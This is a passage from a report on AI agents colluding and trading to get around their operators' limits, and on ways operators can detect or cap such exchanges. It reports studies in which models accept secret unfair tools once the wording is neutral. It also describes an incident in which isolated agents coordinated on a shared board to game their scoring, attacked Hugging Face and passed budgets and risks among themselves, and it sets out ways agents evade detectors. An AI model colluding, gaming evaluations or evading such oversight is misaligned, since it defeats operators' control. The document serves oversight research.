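The experiments also include a rough test of trade. Colluding agents tried to influence the rest of the team by giving misleading advice that sounded helpful, claiming authority, or presenting an action as a favour and asking for something in return. Nakamura and colleagues tried each tactic with three models and three patterns of communication, giving nine comparisons per tactic with colluders who used none of them.

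Offering favours lowered the colluders' average regret in three of the nine cases and raised it in six, once to 2.77 times its earlier level. The colluders sometimes ended up claiming the same job, which left both worse off. Misleading advice worked somewhat better, lowering their regret in five cases. Each result comes from only five random versions of the problem, so the differences could partly be noise. Nothing bound either side to deliver the favours, either. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against the agents' willingness to trade.

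In the hospital setting, the outcome depended heavily on which agents colluded. When the coalition included the agent that hands out supplies, the colluders usually gained an advantage while the hospitals' overall regret stayed about the same as with honest agents, so an operator who watched only the total result would have missed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments had less control and achieved less. The researchers had given the colluders detailed strategies, so the experiment shows what a coalition can do, not how readily one forms. The result suggests that operators should worry most about side contracts with any agent that controls something the others need.

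### Secret tools and the word "unfair"

Nakamura and colleagues gave the agents in their experiments a private channel automatically, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to have one.

The researchers used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze one another for a few steps. Liar's Bar is purely competitive, while Cleanup also rewards some cooperation.

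A player is offered a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool is either a private message channel or a source of strategic hints. If the partner refuses, neither gets the tool. The standard offer openly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and there is no penalty for turning it down.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, accepted all 500 offers of each tool. The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time, but both accepted many of the same offers when the researchers described the tools neutrally, without the language about unfairness.

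| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A model that refuses to cheat may therefore accept the same arrangement if it is described differently. By analogy, an agent that would reject a proposal to get around its operator's budget might agree to "share spare capacity", although Zeng and Rudzicz did not test offers about budgets.

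They also offered tools that were open to all players on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it distinguished fair offers from unfair ones when the wording made the difference clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, so its refusals of the unfair ones may have had little to do with fairness.

Some models were willing partly because of their instructions. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted every offer of the private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The eight models with openly available weights did not change their answers.

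An agent that accepted an offer formed an alliance only if its chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints under the standard wording, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. A mixture of models can evidently obstruct side contracts if some of them refuse, but an operator who runs ten copies of a model that always accepts would not have this protection.

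In games between the four smallest models, allies who received a tool coordinated against the other players, and lasting gaps in scores followed. Some of this coordination may have been obedience, since players in Liar's Bar were instructed in their hints not to challenge their partner, even when they suspected a bluff.

The study is strong evidence that the players were willing to collude within a game. It also bears on their willingness to trade, since partners who spare each other from challenges are exchanging favours. It doesn't show whether a limit would hold, because the players had no budgets to get around. The game also offered the tools, so a player could reasonably think the rules allowed their use. An agent that trades against its operator's rules has no such reason to think trading is allowed.

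### Five dollars with no strings attached

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a credit card with 5 real dollars on it, called it a thank-you gift, and asked each agent to spend it on anything it liked. They wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, but they did run the experiment.

Seven agents refused, one stalled without deciding, and three gave the money to charity. None bought anything for itself. One donor chose the Wikimedia Foundation and asked the researchers to complete the payment. The other two donations came from ChatGPT's browser agent. It chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, when it had access to its memory of the account's owner, a security researcher, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières when memory was switched off.

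Most of the refusals had little to do with whether the agent wanted money. GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to treat the card as compromised and freeze it. MiniMax 2.5 concluded the offer was a scam. One Claude agent cited a safety rule against entering card details into websites. Claude Opus 4.6 said it had no personal desires and no use for purchases, but it had also found the draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that the offer was part of an experiment. An offer of spare tokens from another agent would raise few of these concerns.

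The money was also a gift rather than a side payment, because nobody asked for anything in return. The agents had no task that 5 dollars could help with, so the test could not show whether they would do something for pay. Some of the eleven ran the same family of models in different software, so the sample is effectively smaller than eleven. The result is consistent with the earlier argument that money matters to an agent only if it serves the agent's goal, but it is weak evidence for that argument.

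The experiments with payment contracts, covered in the section on why bargains hold, are better evidence that agents are willing to trade. But the rules of those games allowed the payments, so the agents were not defying anyone by making them.

### The setting of the July 2026 incident

One case outside these designed games involved real budgets and risks. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

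OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had its own task and budget, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began to communicate on a shared board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

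The tasks were unusual. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents could not succeed honestly however long they worked. These agents aimed to learn how OpenAI would score them so they could pass anyway. A method that worked for one would probably work for many others. Agents with separate tasks that they can complete would have less reason to cooperate.

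The evidence also has weaknesses, because the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These analysis agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which could make the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The passages they quote directly from the agents' reasoning are firmer evidence than the counts and summaries.

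### Work passed to an agent with more budget

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the first agent's notes and promised credit and collaboration in return. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "They have [large remaining budget], can take over research" (the bracketed words replace a figure that OpenAI withheld), and then posted a compressed file of its findings and current projects.

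The successor became one of the main coordinators. While it was active, it sent an estimated 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

This was a hand-over of the kind described in the section on budgets. OpenAI had already started the second agent with its own budget, so the hand-over did not raise the agents' total budget. But it meant the first agent's project could continue after that agent's run ended. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

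Of the evidence in this section, the July 2026 incident comes closest to showing agents defeating an actual limit. Each agent's budget capped what that agent could use, but did not cap the total effort that hundreds of agents put into a shared project. However, OpenAI was relying on isolation to keep the agents from working together, so the first safeguard to fail was isolation, not the budgets. OpenAI withheld the budget sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate how much extra effort the pooling made possible.

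### Risk passed to agents with little left to lose

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, while the other agents learned from the result. The successor assigned some agents to find volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. This matches the prediction in an earlier section that a group would pass its risks to the member with the least left to lose, although the risk here was failing a task rather than being punished by the operator.

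An agent might also have little to lose for reasons other than a small remaining budget. Many agents had obtained an answer in a forbidden way and believed that the scoring system would disqualify them for it. Recruiters used this belief to persuade them. One told a hesitant agent that it had no score left to lose, while the result would save hundreds of others.

The belief was wrong. OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared, so some volunteers may have given up a real chance of passing. Whether an agent accepts a risk depends on what it thinks it could lose, and other agents can influence that belief.

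One agent agreed to a risky experiment even though it had a very large budget left. Its reasoning ended: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An operator who closely watched only agents near the end of their budgets would have missed this decision.

Other agents hesitated or declined. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment planned an ambitious version for the end of its own run. It dropped the plan after estimating that the attempt had perhaps a 20% or greater chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5% chance of helping. Another agent promised to take part, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. When a recruiter pressed it to keep its word, it weighed its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it did.

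Agents that volunteered could suffer real losses. In one case, agents urged a volunteer with little budget left to try a step that might shut it down permanently. The volunteer's transcript ends right after the attempt, and the other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat it.

### Persuasion, a shared aim and a few trades

In these accounts, nobody paid the volunteers. The recruiters appealed to promises, the benefit to other agents and the volunteers' own poor prospects. Several volunteers described their actions as altruistic or as a duty to the group.

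Elsewhere on the board, METR found a few explicit trades, though they made up a very small part of the activity. In one, an agent asked another to run a background program that would keep a shared file in place, and offered to do the same in return. The other agent agreed. Each wanted the file to survive if its own run crashed. This is a small example of agents being willing to trade even though their operator had made no provision for it.

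Trade was probably so rare because the agents had a common aim. Analysis agents reviewed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, strengthen the group or return favours. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. If most agents wanted the same information, they had a reason to contribute without payment, like the agents with a shared goal described earlier.

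Agents could still have waited for others to do the work, but the investigators noticed no such free-riding. Training may partly explain this. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigators did not examine this explanation.

If OpenAI had blocked every payment between these agents but left the message board open, it would have stopped only a few trades.

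## Detecting hidden exchanges between agents

An operator that cannot block every exchange between its agents can still look for signs that one took place. A company that runs its own agents can search its software's records of each agent's spending, messages and files. Hidden exchanges are hard to identify in these records because ordinary teamwork leaves most of the same traces.

### What an exchange leaves behind

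| Trace | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer on a ledger | One agent paid another for help | The principal allowed the purchase |
| Use that does not match an agent's own task | The agent worked for someone else | The task was harder than expected |
| Use that rises in one agent as another nears its cap | One agent took over the other's work | An orchestrator reassigned the work |
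| A message or a shared file | The agents made a deal or handed over results | They were working together as intended |

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, present a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that organises records of this kind. They tried it on a run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper, using 13 million tokens, 89% of them through sub-agents. The tool shows reviewers how many tokens each activity and sub-agent used. It also links an agent's read of a shared file to another agent's earlier write. In this run it found 922 such links across 131 separately logged sessions, and could not establish a purpose for 558 of them.

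Pilditch and colleagues were not looking for collusion, so these figures suggest how much unexplained contact a single ordinary run can contain. The file tracing missed direct messages and some shell commands, which are instructions an agent types to the operating system. A recorded read also doesn't prove that the agent used what it read.

### Comparing tokens spent with tokens needed

The company in the running example can estimate how many tokens each agent's assigned task should need and compare that with the agent's meter. If T_i is the estimate for agent i, the gap is

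e_i = x_i − T_i

Suppose A's task should take 40,000 tokens and B's should take 110,000, but B is capped at 100,000. A uses 20,000 tokens to run a search for B, and B uses 3,000 to request it and read the answer. A's meter then shows 60,000 tokens, which is 20,000 more than expected, and B finishes its task with 93,000, which is 17,000 less than expected. The two differences nearly cancel out, as they would if A did part of B's work.

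Chance can produce the same pattern. If honest agents' gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15,000 tokens, about 9% of these agents overspend by 20,000 or more, and about 13% underspend by 17,000 or more. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, so an honest team of ten would have, on average, about one pair that looks at least as suspicious as A and B.

The check therefore depends on how well the company can forecast token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed 30-fold. With that much variation, a surplus of 20,000 tokens on a 40,000-token task would be weak evidence of a hidden exchange.

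Token use is more predictable for some kinds of work. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained software to forecast an agent's token use from records of past runs. With GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, forecasts made before the run were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, and updates during the run by 80,000. On a set of knowledge questions, forecasts made before the run were off by only 8,000 tokens on average, or 15.8% of average use. If the company could forecast A's task with the same percentage error, it would typically be off by about 6,300 tokens, and the search for B would stand out.

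Token use also depends on how the task is worded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. A similar change could add about 12,000 tokens to A's task, more than half of what the search uses. The company could ask the agents for estimates instead, but Bai and colleagues found that models predicted their own token use poorly, with correlations of at most 0.39, and consistently underestimated it. An agent that planned to give tokens away would also have a reason to overstate its needs.

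Even a perfect forecast would miss some exchanges. If A and B each do 20,000 tokens of work for the other, perhaps because each can open files that the other can't, both gaps are only 3,000. Nine helpers that spend 5,000 tokens each can put 45,000 into a project without any of them looking unusual. B can also hide its saving by spending the tokens on something else. Some favors, such as copying out a password or taking a risky step for another agent, use hardly any tokens.

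Timing is another clue, since A's use may jump just as B's approaches its cap. But tests of timing are easy to get wrong, as Murtuza (2026) found in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, using data from a different incident. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza tested whether pairs of edits made close together in time on the same page came from different agents more often than chance would predict.

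The timing test's first result looked highly significant only because the software had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so no random reshuffling of the names could give a higher figure. The corrected test gave the opposite result, because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page. An operator who relied on the timing test alone would have missed that the agents were communicating. A search for the vocabulary they used to pass messages to one another matched 31.6% of all edits.

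### Agents, files and transfers as a network

Looking at agents in pairs can also miss exchanges that pass through a third agent or a shared file. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) records each run of a team of coding agents as a network that changes over time. Agents and files are the nodes. A message is an arrow from one agent to another, a write is an arrow from an agent to a file, and a read is an arrow from a file to an agent. Each arrow is labeled with its time, its size and the number of tokens used.

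If agent A writes notes to a file at 2:00 and agent B reads them at 2:30, the network's arrows lead from A through the file to B. If B reads the file before A writes to it, nothing passes between them. Destefanis and Aste did not study side payments, but an operator could add arrows for money, quota and completed work, and then search the network for two patterns.

One is a cycle. Suppose A runs a search for B, B buys an article for C, and C sends 300 requests to a website for A. Each pair on its own looks like one agent doing another a free favour. The arrows from A to B to C and back to A show that every agent got something in return. The other pattern is a one-way flow, in which A keeps giving to B and nothing comes back. With v_ij for the value of everything that i has given j, the net flow from A to B is

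v_AB − v_BA

A large net flow from A to B may mean that B is paying through a channel the operator can't see, that B owes A a favour, or that the two share a goal and don't need payment.

Both searches come from work on human markets, where traders sometimes buy from one another to fake demand. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) describes an earlier method, by Cao and colleagues, that looks for closed cycles of trades, which leave every trader's holdings unchanged. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021), a study of markets in digital collectibles, treats repeated free transfers from one user to another as a strong sign of a close tie. That sign is probably weaker among AI agents, which often help one another without payment.

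Other signs of hidden exchanges are also unreliable when the traders are software. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made over 280 days on one blockchain through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services. Investigators of human markets look for payments at regular intervals, identical round sums and accounts funded from a common source. Honest agents show all three because they run automatically, pay fixed fees and draw on their owner's account.

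Ling and colleagues mainly checked whether value reached anyone outside a linked group of accounts. They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because an account paid itself or the money only circulated in a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group that was not fully closed. A company could not use this test to find which deals among its own ten agents broke the rules, since all of those deals stay inside the group. It could help trace a payment from agent A to an outside account that then buys something for agent B.

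Payment records alone can also be too narrow to reveal hidden exchanges. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studied a market of AI agents and found that some relationships became visible only when investigators linked transactions with messages, permissions and later changes in the accounts.

To recognise an unusual network, an operator needs to know what a normal one looks like. In the 1,902 runs that Destefanis and Aste recorded, the normal pattern of contact depended heavily on the task. When each of eight agents had to reconcile its instructions with everyone else's, the average agent kept up repeated contact with about 5.5 of the other seven, compared with about 3 when the agents worked on successive steps of a chain. The number of messages could also vary when runs were repeated. Under one configuration, with the same model and prompts, agents sent an average of 31.4 messages per run in one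 set of runs and 2.0 in another.

Agents with nothing to do can look especially suspicious. In the runs where eight agents shared a task with four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. An alarm for agents that communicate more than their task requires would have flagged them first.

An operator also needs to watch messages and files together. When Destefanis and Aste required eight-agent teams to coordinate through files, message tokens in one task fell from about 10,500 per run to 1,700, while tokens spent on files roughly doubled. Their network omits the content of messages and any files that an agent opened with a shell command.

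### Leitner's model of voluntary reports

Detection would be easier if the agents reported their own deals. Leitner proves in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* that traders can have a reason to do this. In the model, two traders insure each other: whichever does well pays the other. Each trader needs only one contract, but nobody can see what others it has signed. A dishonest trader can sign many contracts, collect when its partners owe it money, and default on all of them when it owes them, though it then loses its future income.

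A central body limits how many contracts each trader may sign. It collects voluntary reports of who has signed with whom, and names only the traders who have reached the limit. Other traders then refuse to sign with them.

Suppose a trader that defaults loses 2.5 in future income but expects to gain 1 from each contract it signed intending to default. Defaulting is then profitable with three contracts but not with two. If two traders keep a contract between them secret, each can sign one more than the limit.

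| Limit | Most contracts if all are reported | Most contracts if one is secret | What the traders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, so default doesn't pay | 2, so default doesn't pay | They skip the report to save its small cost |
| 2 | 2, so default doesn't pay | 3, so default pays | They report each other |
| 3 | 3, so default pays | 4, so default pays | They don't sign at all |

In this example, only a limit of two works, even though every trader ends up with a single contract. A trader reports its partner because an unreported partner would have room under the limit to sign a third contract and default. Leitner proves that the right limit gives the same outcome as if secret contracts were impossible, even when reports have a small cost and traders can collude. In some cases, including this one, the limit must be higher than the number of contracts anyone uses.

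The central body must also keep its counts private. If it revealed that a trader already had one contract, others would suspect a planned default and refuse to sign a second. In practice, each trader would then be limited to one contract, and the reason to report would disappear.

Bisin and Guaitoli describe a side contract that keeps teammates from informing on each other. Such a contract would not work here, because a trader that defaults cheats everyone it has signed with, including its partner in the secret deal.

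For AI agents, the scheme suits trade that the operator allows but wants to measure. Suppose agent A has 40,000 spare tokens and offers them to B, C and D for payment in advance. Each buyer has a reason to want A's promises recorded on a register, because A may have sold the same tokens to all three. If the operator bans such trade, B has no reason to report A's promise, since B would be reporting its own offence and would lose the tokens. B also has no reason to report if A does the work before being paid, or if the two share a goal and don't expect to cheat each other. These points are inferences from a theorem about self-interested traders.

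### Leniency and whistleblowing

When a deal is forbidden, an authority can reward the participant who exposes it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on the leniency programmes competition authorities offer to members of price-fixing cartels. The first firm to confess escapes punishment, and later ones get smaller reductions. In a European case against truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel.

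Suppose A expects to gain 4 from keeping a forbidden deal going, and loses 10 if B reports it. If A reports first, it gains and loses nothing. With probability p that B reports, A's expected gain from silence is

4 · (1 − p) − 10 · p

This is negative when p exceeds about 29%, so A has a reason to confess even if it only suspects that B might. Adding a reward of 2 for the first report lowers the threshold to about 14%.

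Idowu and colleagues also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents. Some would work among the others and earn a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms. Others would only watch, or would change the agents' surroundings to see whether a suspicious pattern persisted. These proposals are based mainly on human institutions and simulated markets, and they face four main difficulties.

Even with a complete log, it is hard to tell what caused an exchange. The company may see that A ran a search for B, but not whether the decision came from A's training, B's request or an orchestrator's vague instructions, so punishing A might not address the cause.

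Agents can also change identity. An operator or developer can easily copy, reset or slightly modify an agent, so a penalty attached to the old version may not affect the new one. Leniency then offers little incentive, because avoiding a punishment only benefits an agent that would otherwise have suffered it.

Whether cooperation is good or bad depends on the task. Agents built on the same model may act alike without any agreement, and an operator that punishes agents whenever they act suspiciously alike may discourage useful teamwork.

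Agents can adapt to the detector by varying the size of their transfers, taking turns as helper, or moving to an unmonitored channel. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits in addition to those triggered by an alarm, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect an inspection.

Rewards can also create new forms of collusion. Agents might file false reports, punish those who inform on them, or take turns breaking the rules and reporting each other. In the example, a pair that takes turns loses as long as the reward is smaller than the penalty of 10. But a penalty has little effect on B if it has almost finished its last task, so A could report B and share even a small reward with it.

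### How many flagged teams are colluding

Suppose 1 team in 100 colludes, and a test catches 90% of colluding teams but also flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 teams, 100 collude and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest teams. The share of flagged teams that are colluding is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The company may be able to read the logs of all 585 flagged teams. If it instead shuts them all down, about 85% of the teams it stops will be honest. Either way, it misses 10 colluding teams.

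Requiring a second test to agree can help a great deal. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 colluding teams and about 25 honest ones fail both, so about 77% of those teams are colluding. But the two tests may err on the same teams, for example because both react to heavy use of shared files. If half of the honest teams that fail the first test also fail the second, the share of colluding teams among those that fail both falls to about 25%.

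Current detectors are weaker than the one in this example. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested several on simulated committees of language-model agents, some of which had secret instructions to push the group towards the wrong option. A probe is a small program that looks for signs of collusion in a model's internal activity. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe trained on the agents' own choices caught 45% of attempts, while the best method that relied on public statements caught 5%. If 1 team in 100 colluded, about 31% of the teams the probe flagged would be guilty, compared with about 5% of those flagged from public statements.

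Published accuracy figures can also be misleading. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instructions to collude but refused. Their version of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers, so it was mostly detecting the instructions. An operator that used it might punish an agent that had refused an improper offer and would be a good witness. Mohsin and Rahman also report that in work by Das and colleagues, a probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold after the colluders learned that they were being monitored.

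### Favours that leave no record

A detector has little evidence if the agents never write down their bargain. Leitner quotes an American government release about the energy company Enron, which allegedly arranged for the bank Merrill Lynch to buy some barges temporarily so that Enron would look more profitable. According to the release, Enron promised the bank its profit in "a secret oral 'handshake' side-deal", so the sale was recorded without the promise that explained it.

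Agents can also repay one another by doing nothing. In the auction example, B helped A by bidding zero. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, allies could spare each other from challenges. The agents transfer no tokens, files or money in such cases, so a network of transfers doesn't show these exchanges. Public messages may not reveal them either, since in 57% of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the group's secret choice before the vote.

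An operator can sometimes compare what an agent did with what it could have done, as Nakamura and colleagues do with their measure of regret. Suppose agents A and B review each other's reports and agree to overlook mistakes. The logs would contain only two reviews that found nothing. But the operator could plant ten errors in A's reports and ten similar ones in other agents' reports. If B finds eight of the others' errors and only two of A's, the operator has evidence that B favours A, but not that the two made a bargain.

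This works because the company knows which errors B should have found. It is much harder to judge an agent that stops searching a little early, leaving a promising source for another agent to find. That could be a favour, or the agent may have thought it had found enough.

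## Limits that apply to the whole system

A system-level constraint applies to the combined activity of a group of agents, so moving work or quota from one agent to another doesn't affect it. The operator therefore doesn't need to detect every exchange. Such constraints can still fail, usually because the operator counts the wrong thing or leaves some agents out of the group.

### One shared budget

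The simplest system-level constraint is a single meter for all the agents. If B is the cap on the group, the operator enforces

x_1 + … + x_n ≤ B

Per-agent caps also limit the total to their sum, but that sum grows whenever someone starts another agent. The system-wide limit B holds the total to the same amount however many agents there are, provided that the meter counts them all. This guarantee follows from arithmetic, so it does not depend on the agents' goals.

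Ye and Tan extend the idea to agents that pass part of their budget to sub-agents. Under their conservation law, the budgets an agent hands to sub-agents can never add up to more than its own budget. The law applies separately to tokens, money and every other resource. An orchestrator with 100,000 tokens might keep 20,000 and give 20,000 to each of four sub-agents. If one of these sub-agents starts helpers of its own, their budgets come out of its 20,000. The 31-agent tree in the earlier example could use 3.1 million tokens with separate budgets, but only 100,000 under the conservation law.

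Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve of 10 to 15% and dividing the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents ask for. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens return to a shared pool. Before anyone draws on it, the pool holds

reserve + Σ (b_j − c_j), summed over the agents that have finished

where b_j is agent j's budget and c_j is what it used.

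Suppose the company in the running example has 600,000 tokens for its ten agents. It keeps 60,000 in a shared pool and gives each agent 54,000. Agent A finishes after using 40,000 and returns the other 14,000, so the pool holds 74,000. Agent B's task needs 110,000, and B can draw the missing 56,000 from the pool without paying anyone. If agents could sell their leftover tokens, they would have a reason to delay finishing, because they lose those tokens when they finish.

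### Budgets on paper and actual use

Ye and Tan tested the conservation law on a team of three agents, which gathered material on a topic, analysed it and wrote a report. The team had 100,000 tokens to divide among its members. In 50 trials, each on a different topic, the budgets handed out never added up to more than the team's total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

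The two results are compatible because the software checked the law when it allocated the budgets. It could count an agent's tokens only after each call to the language model ended, so it could block the next call but not stop one that was using too many tokens. If the three budgets in that trial added up to 100,000 tokens and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the team would have used 116,000.

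With n agents that can each overshoot by one call, and at most m tokens per call, total use can approach

B + n · m

With ten agents, a cap of 600,000 tokens and calls of up to 20,000 tokens each, total use can reach 800,000 tokens. The operator can prevent this overrun by reserving the largest possible amount before each call, as *Agent libOS* does. However, when a call turns out to be short, the extra tokens reserved for it are unavailable to other calls while it runs.

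The trials tested the bookkeeping but not how agents would behave if they wanted to get around it, because the agents had no particular reason to trade. Trading within the team could not have changed the total budget, but agents could still look for resources that the meter did not cover.

### A group cap in the running example

Suppose the company keeps its limit of 100,000 tokens per agent and adds a group cap of 600,000, with tokens reserved before each call. The group cap is twice the 300,000 tokens that the agents use on average without trade. The table shows the most that the agents could do in each case.

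| | Per-agent caps only | With a group cap of 600,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by the ten agents | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens used after starting ten more agents | 2,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens spent on one project | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Requests to one website in ten minutes | 6,600 | 6,600 |

Trade can still double the group's total use. It can also put all 600,000 tokens into one project, six times what the company expected a project to receive. To prevent this, the company would need to cap y_k, the total tokens all agents spend on project k, and to know which project each call serves. An agent that helps B's project could record the work under its own project, so the project label should come from something the agent does not control.

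The cap on tokens doesn't limit requests either, so the ten agents would need a shared token bucket for those. If the bucket held up to 60 permits and gained three a second, the agents together could send at most 1,860 requests in ten minutes. Every resource that matters needs its own shared limit, because the agents can still pool any resource the operator forgets to limit.

A shared budget also gives agents a new thing to bargain over, the remaining tokens. When the pool is nearly empty, agent B can gain by paying agent A to leave the last tokens for B. Such a deal changes who gets the tokens but cannot raise the total.

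### One price for everyone

An operator can also charge every agent the same price per unit. A theorem by the economist Hammond suggests that AI agents would then have no reason to trade, but charging the same price does not limit how much they use.

In the earlier model of shadow prices, an agent whose task could use d thousand tokens buys d − 20p thousand when the price is p cents per thousand. Let D be the sum of d over ten agents. As long as every agent buys something, their total use, in thousands of tokens, is

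D − 200p

If the company expects D to be 1,000, a price of 2 cents brings the total down to its target of 600,000 tokens. If the tasks turn out to be harder and D is 1,400, the agents buy a million tokens at the same price.

The company could instead auction a fixed 600,000 tokens and let the bids set the price. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions as a fair way to share resources among agents. Agents can agree to bid low, as the learning agents with payment policies did in the earlier simulations. If the price is meant only to ration tokens, the company then loses some revenue and tokens may go to less useful tasks, but the group still cannot use more than 600,000.

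A price also loses its effect when an outside sponsor pays it, because the agent can then buy as much as the sponsor will fund. A cap on quantity works however much money the agents have, so it is the safer choice when too much use would do serious harm.

### Counting agents by who controls them

A group cap requires a rule about who belongs to the group. Market regulators treat all the accounts one person controls as one, and a company can similarly add up the use of every agent it starts, along with those agents' sub-agents and successors. An agent that appears under several names still has only one cap.

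A company can use its own list of agents to count them together under one limit, but a website would need a reliable certificate of whom each visiting agent serves. Even with such certificates, the website would count agents from two companies separately if they had secretly agreed to work together.

Counting by owner can also be too strict, because a university whose agents serve 5,000 researchers would get the same allowance as a one-person firm. The website could give larger organisations more, for example in proportion to their number of human users, but organisations would then have a reason to exaggerate that number.

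### Prohibited combinations of abilities

Some harms depend on what agents can do together, regardless of how much of a resource they use. Suppose agent A can read confidential customer records but cannot send messages outside the company, while agent B can send them but cannot read the records, so neither can leak the records alone. If B pays A to post a record in their shared channel, B can leak it without having access to the file.

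Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves in general terms that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe group. The proof needs only three capabilities and one joint rule. Let u_1 be reading the records, u_2 sending messages outside and f leaking the records, which the company forbids. The rule is

u_1 and u_2 together give f

Spera defines the closure of a set of abilities as the set you get by adding the result of every rule whose conditions are met, and repeating until nothing new appears. Agent A's closure is just {u_1} and agent B's is {u_2}, so each is safe on its own. Together they start with {u_1, u_2}, so the rule applies and their closure contains f.

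Checking one agent at a time misses the danger only when a rule needs several abilities at once, because if every rule has a single condition, some member can already reach anything the group can reach. Spera notes that logicians and security researchers have long known of similar effects, and presents the contribution as a precise account of them for AI agents.

The same framework gives a test for a group. A minimal unsafe set is a combination of abilities that leads to something forbidden, but would no longer do so if any one ability were missing. If A_i is the set of abilities of agent i, and each agent is safe alone, then the group is unsafe exactly when

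M ⊆ A_1 ∪ … ∪ A_n for some minimal unsafe set M

A company with ten agents does not need to test all 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Removing abilities never makes a safe set unsafe, so if all ten agents pass the test together, every smaller group passes too. Testing only the 45 pairs would not be enough, because a rule might need three abilities that three different agents hold.

Testing one group is fast because computing the closure takes time proportional to n + m · k, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules, and each rule has at most k conditions. Listing every minimal unsafe set in advance would make later checks simpler, but the list can be very long. If a forbidden action needs 20 ingredients and agents can obtain each in two ways, there are more than a million such sets.

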